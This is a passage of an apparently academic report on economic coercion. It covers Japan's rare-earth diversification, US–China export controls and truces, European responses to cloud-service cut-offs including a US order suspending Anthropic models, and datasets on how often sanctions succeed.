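Japan's response was therefore out of proportion to what it had lost, because it was preparing for a worse embargo that might come later, as Germany had in the 1930s. When the dispute over the islands flared up again in 2012, China did not repeat the stoppage.

### What Japan paid for

Terazawa, an official at Japan's trade ministry, put together a package worth a little over $1 billion to make the country less vulnerable. In an interview carried by Khaleej Times, he said critics had accused him of asking for far more than he needed. The largest investment went to Lynas, an Australian company that planned to mine rare earths in Australia and refine them in Malaysia but was short of money.

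Lynas's project predated the embargo, and coercion brought it money, as it did for Urenco and CIPS. A photograph in The New York Times' *How Japan Built a Rare-Earth Supply Chain Without China* shows the company's Malaysian refinery already under construction in February 2011.

The Japan Organization for Metals and Energy Security (JOGMEC), a state agency, made most of these investments, often with the trading house Sojitz. Sanderson lists the main ones.

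| Year | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Lynas, light rare earths | $250 million |
| 2020 | Lofdal, Namibia, heavy rare earths | $12 million |
| 2022 | Lynas, further exploration | $9 million |
| 2023 | Lynas, heavy rare earths | $134 million |
| 2025 | Caremag refinery, France, heavy rare earths | up to €110 million |

Japan also had to keep paying after the emergency. According to Quartz's *Japan's rare earths strategy has lessons for US, Europe*, the lenders changed the terms of the Lynas loan in 2016 to save the company from bankruptcy, and again in 2019 to give Japan priority supply until 2038. In March 2026 Lynas agreed to sell 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, for at least $110 a kilogram. Neodymium oxide had sold for about $73 a kilogram in 2025. A private buyer would have had little reason to support Lynas through the years when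 China was selling normally.

JOGMEC also holds stockpiles, and Japanese manufacturers have worked on recycling magnets and using less dysprosium in new ones. It is hard to say how much of the fall in dependence came from these measures, but *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* found that China's 2010 restrictions set off technological responses among foreign industries that used rare earths. It concludes that such responses may be strong enough to leave those industries better off than before. Other efforts failed. Japan signed a deal to mine Vietnam's large deposits, but Argus' *Japan aims to diversify rare earth supply* (2023) reports that more than a decade later Vietnam was still producing little.

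### How far Japan's dependence fell

Japan's dependence on China for rare earths has clearly fallen since 2010, when China supplied nearly 90 percent of its imports, but recent estimates do not show that it is still falling. The estimates do not form a consistent yearly series. Argus put China's share at more than two-thirds at the beginning of 2023, while Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026) gives 60 percent and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* (2026) gives 80 percent. *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports* (Maekawa and Inajima, 2026) uses customs data and reports a share of about 76 percent in January 2026, up 3.4 points on a year earlier. Imports vary a lot from month to month, so the January figure is weak evidence of a trend.

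In that month Japan imported 1,127 tonnes from China, 221 from Vietnam and 79 from France. Only about one tonne came from Malaysia, where Lynas has its refinery. Some of Lynas's output may reach Japan through Vietnam, where Japanese firms have invested in magnet plants, and it would then appear as Vietnamese in the customs figures.

Tonnage is also a poor measure of vulnerability, because cheap elements make up most of the weight. Suppose a country imports 980 tonnes of lanthanum and cerium and 20 tonnes of dysprosium, all from China. If it buys half of the cheap material elsewhere, China's share falls from 100 to 51 percent. But the country still gets all its dysprosium from China, so its car factories are just as exposed to a cutoff.

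Sanderson calls Japan the most successful country outside China at diversifying its rare earth supply, but finds that it still relies on China for high-purity dysprosium and terbium. Lynas began processing heavy rare earths in Malaysia only in 2025, and *Japan's Sojitz begins importing heavy rare earths from Australia* describes the first shipments to Japan. Under a March 2026 agreement, Japan is to get up to 75 percent of Lynas's heavy rare earth output.

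A new dispute tested these arrangements in January 2026, when China banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) for any purpose that could strengthen the Japanese military. The ban came after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would come to Taiwan's defence. In February China named 20 Japanese organisations that could receive no such goods and put 20 more, including the magnet maker TDK, on a watch list. Washinmura's *China's Rare Earth Exports Stall, Japan Scrambles for Alternatives* (2026) quotes an unnamed Japanese executive as saying in June that export permits for magnets containing dysprosium were almost impossible to get. This is a single remark, but it fits the trade data. Japan had built an alternative supply of light rare earths but was only starting on heavy ones such as dysprosium.

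### The controls of April 2025

In 2010 China had the refineries but no modern export control law, which may be why it never admitted to an embargo. It passed such a law in 2020 and added detailed rules for dual-use goods in December 2024. Since 2024 only two state-backed groups have been eligible for mining and smelting quotas. China thus met both of Farrell and Newman's conditions for using a network hub to coerce other states.

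China used its export control powers during the 2025 tariff fight. Japan's Ministry of Finance (2025) gives the sequence. On April 2 the United States announced an additional 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and on April 4 China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and related products. By April 11 each country had raised its new tariffs on the other to 125 percent. In Geneva on May 12, each cancelled 91 percentage points of its increase and suspended another 24 points for 90 days. In London on June 9 and 10, they apparently agreed to loosen the rare earth restrictions.

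Under the controls, China's magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, its dysprosium oxide exports dropped to zero in May, and some carmakers and suppliers stopped production lines. China then began issuing licences. Magnet exports to the United States were back at their 2024 average by July, and China exported more magnets in 2025 than in 2024, but its exports of the seven controlled elements fell over the year. Selling finished magnets while restricting their ingredients lets China keep foreign customers and makes it harder for foreign magnet makers to compete.

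Sanderson thinks the controls probably influenced Trump's decision to cut tariffs, but tariffs above 100 percent were also hurting American importers. Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations adds that China had closed its market to American goods, counting on complaints from farm states. China may also have had a domestic motive for the April controls. It depends on Myanmar for heavy rare earths, and in March 2025 imports from there were 89 percent lower than a year earlier, after a rebel army seized the mines and imposed a levy. Restricting exports a month later kept scarce material at home.

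The licences also had a panopticon effect, and Beijing may now know more about some Western supply chains than the companies at the end of them do. Applicants had to tell the Chinese commerce ministry who would use the material and for what, and German carmakers had to promise with each batch of magnets not to use them for military purposes.

### October 2025 and the truce

The second round is the clearer case of retaliation. At the end of September 2025 BIS, the American export control agency, issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own by 50 percent or more. On October 9 China announced its broadest controls so far, which added five more elements and covered goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for more than 0.1 percent of their value. A magnet made in Vietnam and sold to Germany for $1,000 could have needed Chinese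 permission if it contained just over $1 of Chinese rare earths. Chinese lawyers compared the rule on goods made abroad with the American rules on foreign-made chips.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and in November both governments suspended their newest measures for a year. The United States put off the Affiliates Rule and, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), an extra 100 percent tariff due to start that month. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the rule's suspension as an exchange for China's suspension of its rare earth restrictions. One hub state suspended a specific export control because another threatened to use its own. This is better evidence for the power of rare earths than the tariff cuts in May, which had several possible causes.

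| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| China's October 2025 controls | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| American Affiliates Rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

China also still prohibits supplying American military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The latest extensions lasted only two months. In late November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on trading partners with excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 percent tariff on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond.

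### China's order against American sanctions

On May 2, 2026, China turned to a different kind of countermeasure when its commerce ministry forbade anyone to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners for trading in Iranian oil. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Takayama, 2026), this was apparently the first full use of rules that China issued in 2021 against foreign laws applied outside their own territory. The refiners can now sue in Chinese courts if a bank refuses their payments, an insurer refuses to cover them or a shipping company refuses to carry their cargo.

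The order is aimed at US secondary sanctions, which threaten foreign firms that deal with Washington's targets. China had long denounced these sanctions but quietly tolerated Chinese companies that obeyed them. A foreign bank with branches in Shanghai and New York may now break Chinese law if it complies with the sanctions, and may lose access to dollars if it doesn't. China has gone further than Europe did with INSTEX by adding its own penalty.

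It is unclear how many firms will change their behaviour. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, replied that companies that ignored the sanctions would face secondary sanctions. Takayama expects firms that rely heavily on the dollar and the American market will probably keep obeying Washington, and he notes that the Chinese rules allow exemptions. Chinese banks might scale back their dealings with the refiners to protect their access to dollars.

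### Does mutual dependence steady the relationship?

The United States and China depend on each other because each controls a hub the other needs. China needs American chip technology and access to dollars, and the United States needs Chinese magnets and refined minerals. Farrell and Newman's *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, argues that the weapons Washington once had largely to itself are spreading, and that the United States is beginning to experience what its own targets did. China's record since 2020 supports this. It copied the American legal tools, including their reach into third countries, and used them successfully against the United States.

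A more hopeful view is that two states able to hurt each other will both hold back. The harshest measures of autumn 2025 never took full effect, and both governments have extended the truce. In *Can Interdependence Persist in Tense Times?*, Faure and Jean (2026) summarise a conference at which Setser argued that the world economy cannot really split while China's trade surplus and America's deficit are so large, because each requires the other. They conclude that tensions have not significantly reduced global interdependence so far.

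But some speakers at the same conference thought the balance favoured China, because it could threaten to withhold inputs with less political and economic harm to itself than the United States or Europe would suffer. The truce also did not stop China from banning dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026 and to seven European companies in April. Mutual dependence seems to have kept the two largest powers from using their most damaging measures against each other, but left each free to use milder ones and to press states with less leverage.

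The United States and China are both trying to become less dependent on each other while the truce lasts. The American government committed almost $3 billion to rare earth companies in 2025 and 2026. Firms have announced plans for up to 50,000 tonnes a year of American magnet capacity by 2030, compared with current imports of about 3,000 tonnes. Many of these plants may never open, but if enough do, the United States will have less reason for restraint. China will also have less reason for restraint as its chips improve. Even if the restraint is real, it may therefore be temporary.

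### Weeks to hurt, years to replace

China's April 2025 controls stopped some production lines within about two months. A car factory uses up magnets every day, so a cut-off affects it much sooner than it affects a data centre. Japan first invested in Lynas in 2011, but the company did not process heavy rare earths until 2025.

The fourteen-year gap overstates how long the engineering takes, though. JOGMEC made its first large investment in heavy rare earths in 2023, and Lynas was processing them two years later at a site it already ran. Magnet plants can also be built fairly quickly. The German company Vacuumschmelze announced a supply agreement with General Motors in January 2023 and opened a factory in South Carolina in 2025. Much of Japan's delay came from low prices and the lack of a new embargo to make heavy rare earths seem urgent.

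New supply takes years to develop, because a mine has to be financed, a refinery built and customers found for both. A state that starts only when the cut-off comes is therefore too late, and one that starts earlier has to keep spending while the hub state is still selling cheaply. A six-month stockpile would have outlasted the 2010 stoppage, but it would cover only part of the time needed to develop new supply.

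## Cloud services: how allies reacted to the risk of being cut off

Cloud services are computing power, storage and software that providers run in their own data centres and customers use over the internet. Customers cannot stockpile them, so an interruption hurts much sooner than a shortage of magnets. When a network fault stopped Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft products in November 2026, the failure spread worldwide within an hour, according to Khaleej Times' *'Deeply sorry': Microsoft apologises for global disruption, to issue full report* (2026). A union said that British health staff taking emergency calls could not pass on patients' details in the normal way. A government order to an American provider could have a similar effect.

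Europe buys most of its cloud services from American companies, and the United States has not sanctioned any European government. European reactions therefore show how allies of the hub state respond to the fear of being cut off.

### Three interruptions

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. heise online's *Criminal Court* says that the court was almost paralysed and that German critics were calling for alternatives to American software.

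Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never suspended its services to the court itself. The company's president, Brad Smith, also denied to Politico that it had suspended services to the court, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Microsoft thus acknowledged that Khan had lost his access but did not make clear who switched it off. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court had made the decision, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When an MP objected that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, Milward answered, "We did", but maintained that the court decides which of its users have accounts.

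The closure of the chief prosecutor's account would worry other customers, whoever closed it. If Microsoft did, it carried out an American order against an international court in an allied country. If the court did, the sanction was enough to make it cut off its own chief prosecutor.

Nayara Energy, an Indian company whose main owners include the Russian oil company Rosneft, has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft suspended services to the company. Employees could not open official emails or the data they needed for work, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft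 suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

Within days Microsoft had restored Nayara's services and was talking to the EU about keeping them running. Nayara told WorldECR, in *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), that the court had disposed of the case in its favour. But Nayara's lawyer had told the judge that the matter was resolved, so the case probably settled little about what the sanctions required. An American company had enforced European law against a refinery in India, so governments other than the United States can also act through American providers.

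The broadest interruption came on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* (2026) explains that the company could not identify users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

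The government cited national security. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the method too minor to justify the order, though it had an interest in saying so. According to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the ban after about three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to coordinate its safety rules and releases with the government and to report malicious activity.

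These interruptions showed that a provider may have to cut off a customer even when it has no complaint against them. None of the interruptions was an attempt to make an allied government change its policy.

### What politicians said

Many of the allies' reactions were verbal. After the Khan case, Kathmann, a Dutch member of parliament, asked whether American sanctions could cost Dutch citizens their Microsoft accounts and even their bank accounts, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft's ICC blockade*. The British government was more relaxed. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025), it noted that Microsoft had denied blocking Khan's account, and it declined to comment further.

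By February 2026 some British MPs were less easily reassured. Charlie Maynard began his questions to Milward with President Trump's threat a month earlier to put tariffs on eight NATO allies over Greenland. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked how Britain could protect itself when the United States controlled cloud services that Britain relied on. Milward replied that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that bought one of its greatest exports. Byrne objected that Washington had been threatening to invade Greenland, and asked who could say the White House would not suspend cloud services in the future. The MPs' concern seems to have come at least as much from a general loss of trust in Washington as from one man's email.

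Allies reacted again when Fable 5 was suspended. France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that a "kill switch" threatened work in mathematics and the advanced sciences. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, raised technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

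### The EU's proposed law

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026, and in December it was still a proposal. Two members of the European Parliament presented a draft report on it on November 11, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Parliament has not yet settled its position, and the member states must also agree. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption and describes the core of the law as highly likely to pass.

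The Act would require every public body to assess the risk of foreign control before buying cloud services, then choose a provider that meets one of four assurance levels. *Cloud* (2026), a German magazine article, reports the Commission's estimates of how much public-sector work belongs at each level.

| Level | What the provider must do | Expected share of public-sector work | Can an American provider qualify? |
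|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep data and infrastructure in the EU | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Also run the service from the EU and shield it from foreign access, sanctions and trade controls | 20% | Perhaps, by separating its European business |
| 3 | Be under EU ownership and control, or come from a country the Commission has recognised | 9% | In practice only through a joint venture with a European partner |
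| 4 | Show that nobody outside the EU controls the provider or its software | 1% | No |

Keeping data in Europe protects customers less than it appears to. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies served with a valid order to hand over data they control, wherever the data are stored. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that Microsoft's representatives concede they cannot rule out such a disclosure. This is a panopticon effect, and a chokepoint effect is just as possible. A European data centre would not have kept Khan's mailbox open under a sanction that Microsoft had to obey, or kept Fable 5 running after Anthropic switched it off.

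Level 2 deals with both dangers directly, but it is also where the law is most likely to disappoint. A company with an American parent can promise to contest an order, but it cannot promise to ignore the order if it loses. Milward said that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end". Microsoft also sells a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time, which is perhaps more useful to a customer than the legal promise. The Parliament's draft report warns of "sovereignty washing", where a label suggests more independence than the service provides.

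According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the draft report would also widen the law by requiring private companies in critical sectors to make similar assessments, though only for the activities that essential services depend on. A bank, for example, might have to move its payment system but not its staff email.

The Anthropic order cannot have prompted the Act, because the Commission had published the proposal nine days earlier. According to Mondaq, the Commission treated the order as vindication. Gaia-X, a European project to link cloud providers under common rules, was already pursuing the Act's aim several years earlier, before any of the three interruptions. Its chief executive later admitted that there was "never a common definition of what digital sovereignty means", according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. As with Urenco's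 enrichment plants and China's chip fund, the shock gave new support to something governments already wanted.

### Contracts and software that moved

The European Commission has changed how it buys cloud services. It set eight sovereignty criteria for a 2025 tender, and in April 2026 it awarded the contract to four groups made up mostly of European providers. It wants other public bodies to follow its example. The contract moves actual spending to different suppliers, but it covers the needs of only one institution, which was itself promoting the policy.

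A new contract does not mean that the old systems have moved. On June 4, 2026, the European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, as the default in the browsers of its 720 members and their staff. This was little progress toward moving systems, because changing a default setting moves no stored data and is easy to reverse.

Other institutions went further. In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving its administration's email from Microsoft to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. Austria's armed forces replaced Microsoft's office programs the same year. The International Criminal Court, the only one of these institutions hit by American sanctions, decided in autumn 2025 to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government. Schleswig-Holstein had decided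 to switch before Khan lost his account, so that incident cannot explain its decision.

These moves involve email and documents, which are easier to transfer than the databases and custom applications behind a tax office or a hospital. They can also be reversed, and so fail Tan's test of lasting change. Munich moved most of its city computers to the open-source Linux system over about a decade, then voted in 2017 to go back to Windows.

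### American providers' share of the market

The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the EU cloud market and European providers hold 13 percent, according to a European Parliament study cited in *Cloud*. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, reports that European providers' share fell from about 26 percent in 2017 to 10 percent now, while Raconteur dates the same fall to between 2017 and 2020.

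The sources disagree about the size of European providers' share, perhaps because they count different services or use figures from different years. They agree that it fell by at least half. By Raconteur's dates, most of the loss came before any of the three interruptions, while European governments were funding alternatives. None of these figures shows a recovery since 2025, although they are too coarse to reveal a small one.

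### Why customers stay

Fewer than 1 percent of British cloud customers change provider in a year, and 59 percent of organisations name the difficulty and cost of switching as their main concern about the market, according to Sim and colleagues. These figures cover ordinary commercial customers as well as governments, which suggests that customers would strongly tend to stay with their providers even without political considerations.

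Price is one reason. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* points out that a company with a worldwide cloud has economies of scale and can also reserve scarce processors in advance and give startups free credit. The provider UKCloud collapsed even though being British was supposed to be its advantage.

The difficulty of switching providers also depends on which features a customer uses. A customer that rents a plain virtual computer can copy its contents to another provider fairly easily. One that has built its systems around a provider's own database, login and monitoring services has to rewrite them, and its engineers have to learn new tools while keeping the old system running. Staying with the same company but insisting on local service also limits the features available. Milward said that Microsoft's cloud gave access to around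 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 were available from Britain.

Moving to a European provider would still leave the customer dependent on foreign chips. The EU relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). An American order to close an account would not reach a French company that has its own Nvidia processors, but the United States could still stop it from buying more. Nvidia's new requirement that neoclouds outside the United States run its location software would presumably cover European ones.

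Even so, owning the chips gives some protection, because an embargo on new ones takes effect much more slowly than an account closure. That protection would disappear if someone could disable the chips remotely.

AI models are the easiest part to replace. Sim and colleagues note that some software lets customers switch between models from different companies, and that nobody can withdraw an open model once users have downloaded it. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, its customers could fall back on an older Claude model the same day, but that model was also American. By 2025 the United States had produced 40 leading AI models, China 15 and Europe three.

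### Insurance on a small part of the risk

The Commission's plan is better described as insurance than as decoupling, which would mean a lasting fall in Europe's use of American providers. There is no sign of such a fall. The plan would reserve the most sensitive tenth of public-sector work (levels 3 and 4) largely for providers under European control, and accept dependence on American companies for most of the rest. In the terms of weaponized interdependence, this is an anti-coercion policy because it would improve Europe's alternatives to American providers where a cut-off would do the most damage.

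On September 16, 2026, three months after European researchers lost access to Fable 5, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe needed its own computing capacity, mainly for national security, and that it did not have to develop frontier technology itself to gain the most value from it. The Act aims to triple data centre capacity, but according to *Cloud* it does not restrict who may build the centres, so American companies could own much of the new capacity. The Commission is also seeking €20 billion of public and private money for very large AI data centres.

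Sim and colleagues recommend that Britain go no further than this. They favour "managed dependence" for the cloud, in which a government protects its most sensitive systems and promotes common standards instead of paying for a national champion. Their institute has received large donations from Larry Ellison, a founder of the American cloud company Oracle, so it is not neutral, but the switching figures and the fate of UKCloud support its argument.

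Little can be concluded yet from the unchanged market shares, because organisations take many years to replace large computer systems and the main European law will not apply until late 2027 at the earliest. If Parliament's wider version passes, the law will cover energy companies, hospitals and banks as well as public offices. But the same shares fell throughout an earlier period of European promises, and American providers are already adapting to keep their customers. Google, for example, works with S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales.

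Europe has reacted differently from China partly because it has less power over buyers. Beijing could stop its companies from taking chips they had ordered, while the Commission can only propose rules for public bodies and needs 27 governments to agree to them. Europe also has less reason to act, because it doubts Washington's reliability but doesn't expect a war with the United States. For now, a European bank that prefers its American cloud provider can renew the contract.

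## How often targets yield and how their publics react

The best-known cases of economic coercion are mostly long and dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often coercion works. Scholars have therefore compiled lists of hundreds of episodes and recorded how each ended. Estimates of the success rate range from about 4 to 56 percent, depending on the list and who does the counting. None of the lists separates coercion through hubs from ordinary trade bans, aid cuts and arms embargoes, so these estimates are for economic coercion in general.

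### What the datasets count

In the 1980s, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott began what is now the oldest list of sanctions cases still in wide use. The third edition of their book, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), uses 174 case studies. It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. A good result to which sanctions contributed substantially therefore counts (3 × 3 = 9), but a complete victory to which they contributed little does not (4 × 2 = 8).

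About a third of the cases between 1914 and 2006 pass this test, according to Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*. The scale ignores some of governments' reasons for imposing sanctions. President Reagan imposed mild sanctions after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and officials hardly expected Moscow to change its policy. Satisfying public outrage at home does not count as success, according to an essay on the book's data in Cato Unbound.

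The fourth release of the Global Sanctions Data Base (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues 2025) covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. For each objective that the sanctioning government declared, the database records a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement, a failure, or sanctions still in place. These codings are based on official documents and announcements, mostly from the side that imposed the sanctions. They may overstate success, because a government that wants to end its sanctions has a reason to announce that they worked.

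The number of sanctions programmes in force has risen from about 200 to about 600 in a decade, and governments rarely lift them. This makes success rates hard to calculate. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, count 455 cases in which the sender said it was defending human rights. About 40 percent succeeded at least partly, 5 percent ended in a settlement, 15 percent failed and 40 percent are still in place. Counting the ongoing cases as failures gives a success rate of 40 percent, but some of those sanctions began only last year and may still work. Excluding them raises the rate to two thirds, but leaves out sanctions that have achieved nothing for decades.

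Neither list is much use for studying threats, and the Global Sanctions Data Base leaves them out entirely. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset (TIES) was designed to fill this gap. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes 1,412 cases in which a government demanded a policy change and threatened or imposed sanctions. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. Nearly half of the cases are pure trade disputes, and the United States was the main sender in 48 percent.

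### Three definitions and two denominators

The measured rate at which targets yield in the TIES dataset depends heavily on definitions. In 388 cases, the coders could not establish the outcome or the dispute was still going on.

| What counts as success | Cases | Share of all 1,412 | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave way, wholly or partly | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
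| Coders judged that the sender did better than the target | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |
| The target gave way or the two sides settled | 576 | 40.8% | 56% |

Reviews of the field often report that coercion works more than half the time once threats are included. In the 2014 figures, this is true only if settlements in which the sender also made concessions count as successes and cases with unknown outcomes are left out. Leaving those cases out probably inflates the success rate, because a forgotten threat is less likely to have a recorded outcome than one that made the target back down publicly.

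The cases are also not always independent. TIES has a separate case for each target, so a single American policy can produce dozens. Of the 186 cases from 2000 to 2005 that were not about trade, 71 were American threats to sanction members of the new International Criminal Court unless they signed treaties exempting Americans from prosecution.

The sharpest dispute is over what caused the target to change its policy. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition of Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's book and accepted five. He thought military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and he found no evidence that the target had conceded anything in eight. He excluded six as trade disputes and called three indeterminate.

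Pape counted a success only if no other explanation of the concession was more credible. This is a reasonable test of whether sanctions can replace war, which was his question, but it is too strict for judging whether they add anything to other kinds of pressure. Pressure over nuclear fuel probably contributed to South Korea's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, but it would be hard to credit under Pape's rule because Washington could also withdraw its military protection.

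Coverage in all three datasets also ends once the target complies. ZTE's capitulation in 2018 would count as a complete success, and China's later efforts to do without American chips would not appear. The success rates therefore measure how often targets yield, but provide almost no information about how often they decouple afterwards.

### The threats nobody had to carry out

The selection effect that Miller described for nuclear weapons programmes applies to all these lists. Governments that would give in to sanctions tend to do so before any are imposed, so imposed sanctions look less effective than coercion as a whole, which includes threats.

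Suppose a hub state makes demands of 100 governments, and 40 of them would rather comply than live under sanctions. Thirty of these comply when threatened. The other ten suspect a bluff and wait. The hub state then sanctions all 70 governments that have not complied, and those ten give in. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions finds ten successes in 70, or 14 percent, although 40 of the 100 governments complied.

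Of the 576 successes in the TIES dataset under its broadest definition of success, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions had begun. Governments made threats in somewhere between 567 and all 1,412 cases, so threats alone won a concession or settlement between 19 and 46 percent of the time. Once sanctions began, 37 percent of targets gave way or settled. These percentages count unknown outcomes as failures. Lists of imposed sanctions therefore miss many successes, but the figures do not show that threats are more likely to work than sanctions.

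That 37 percent is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the theory. If targets could perfectly foresee what they would do, nearly all of those that were going to yield would have done so at the threat stage. Many evidently wait, perhaps because they doubt the sender's resolve or misjudge the cost. Some researchers model sanctions as bargaining between the sender and the target, but tests of this model on the TIES data have found little evidence that states behave as it predicts, especially after sanctions start. The selection effect is real, but targets make more mistakes than the simplest account of it allows.

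Felbermayr and colleagues argue that a state has to punish some of the governments that defy it, or nobody will believe its next threat. This helps explain why governments keep imposing sanctions that mostly fail. A failed sanction may still make governments more likely to yield to later threats. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody records those successes.

Threats are more likely to succeed when the demand is clear and the target expects to lose a lot. Because earlier studies disagreed about these conditions, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, tested which findings held under different statistical models, for both threats and imposed sanctions. The effect of the cost to the target was among the better-supported findings. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, also find that this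 cost matters strongly. They also find that threats become more effective relative to imposed sanctions when the two states know each other's intentions better, as measured by alliance ties, and when the sender is a democracy, whose leaders suffer politically if they back down.

Threats of sanctions may also have become somewhat less effective. Before the 1970s, a country much larger than its rival was slightly less likely to have sanctions in place against it. Since the 1990s, the larger country has been more likely to have them in place, and the gap has widened. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that large countries used to get their way by threatening sanctions, whereas smaller countries now have more trading partners to turn to and defy them. That would be a kind of backlash visible in the aggregate data. But the United States also became freer to impose sanctions when the Cold War ended,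 which could produce the same pattern without any change in how targets respond.

### Why allies yield more than adversaries

Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) gives another reason why sanctions fail so often. Governments use them mainly against adversaries, who are the least likely to give way. He distinguishes adversaries from allies by their conflict expectations, meaning how much each side expects future disputes with the other.

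Suppose that sanctions would cost a target $12 billion and giving up the disputed policy would cost it $10 billion. The target should comply. But if the sender is a rival, the target may expect it to use the concession to extract another $5 billion later. Complying would then cost $15 billion, so the target holds out. The rival still has reason to impose the sanctions, because it gains from weakening an enemy even if the enemy never gives in. An ally is more willing to concede because it does not expect a friend to exploit the concession, but the sender is reluctant to hurt a friend and rarely tries to coerce one.

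Drezner tested the argument with statistics and with case studies that included Russia's pressure on other former Soviet republics and American efforts to keep nuclear weapons out of both Koreas. South Korea, an American ally, gave up its programme within a few years, while North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 after decades of American sanctions. But North Korea also had far less trade with the United States to lose, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from expecting conflict.

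Felbermayr and colleagues list conflict expectations among the factors that research has found to make sanctions less successful. Gurney, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence*, object that Drezner treats each government as a single rational actor, uninfluenced by companies, factions or citizens. The TIES data also cast doubt on his argument, because Japan, South Korea and the European Union are among the most frequent targets, which does not suggest reluctance to coerce friends. Many of those cases are probably trade disputes, where the sender risks little, and the paradox may hold only for security disputes.

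If Drezner is right, China was never likely to make a major concession to American chip controls, however much they hurt, because it expects further conflict with Washington. European banks, by contrast, obeyed the sanctions on Iran. But the allies that yield most readily include the states best able to build alternatives, as the uranium customers of the 1970s did. A state can yield now and decouple later, so a hub state that coerces its friends because coercion works on them may be using up the part of its power that is hardest to replace.

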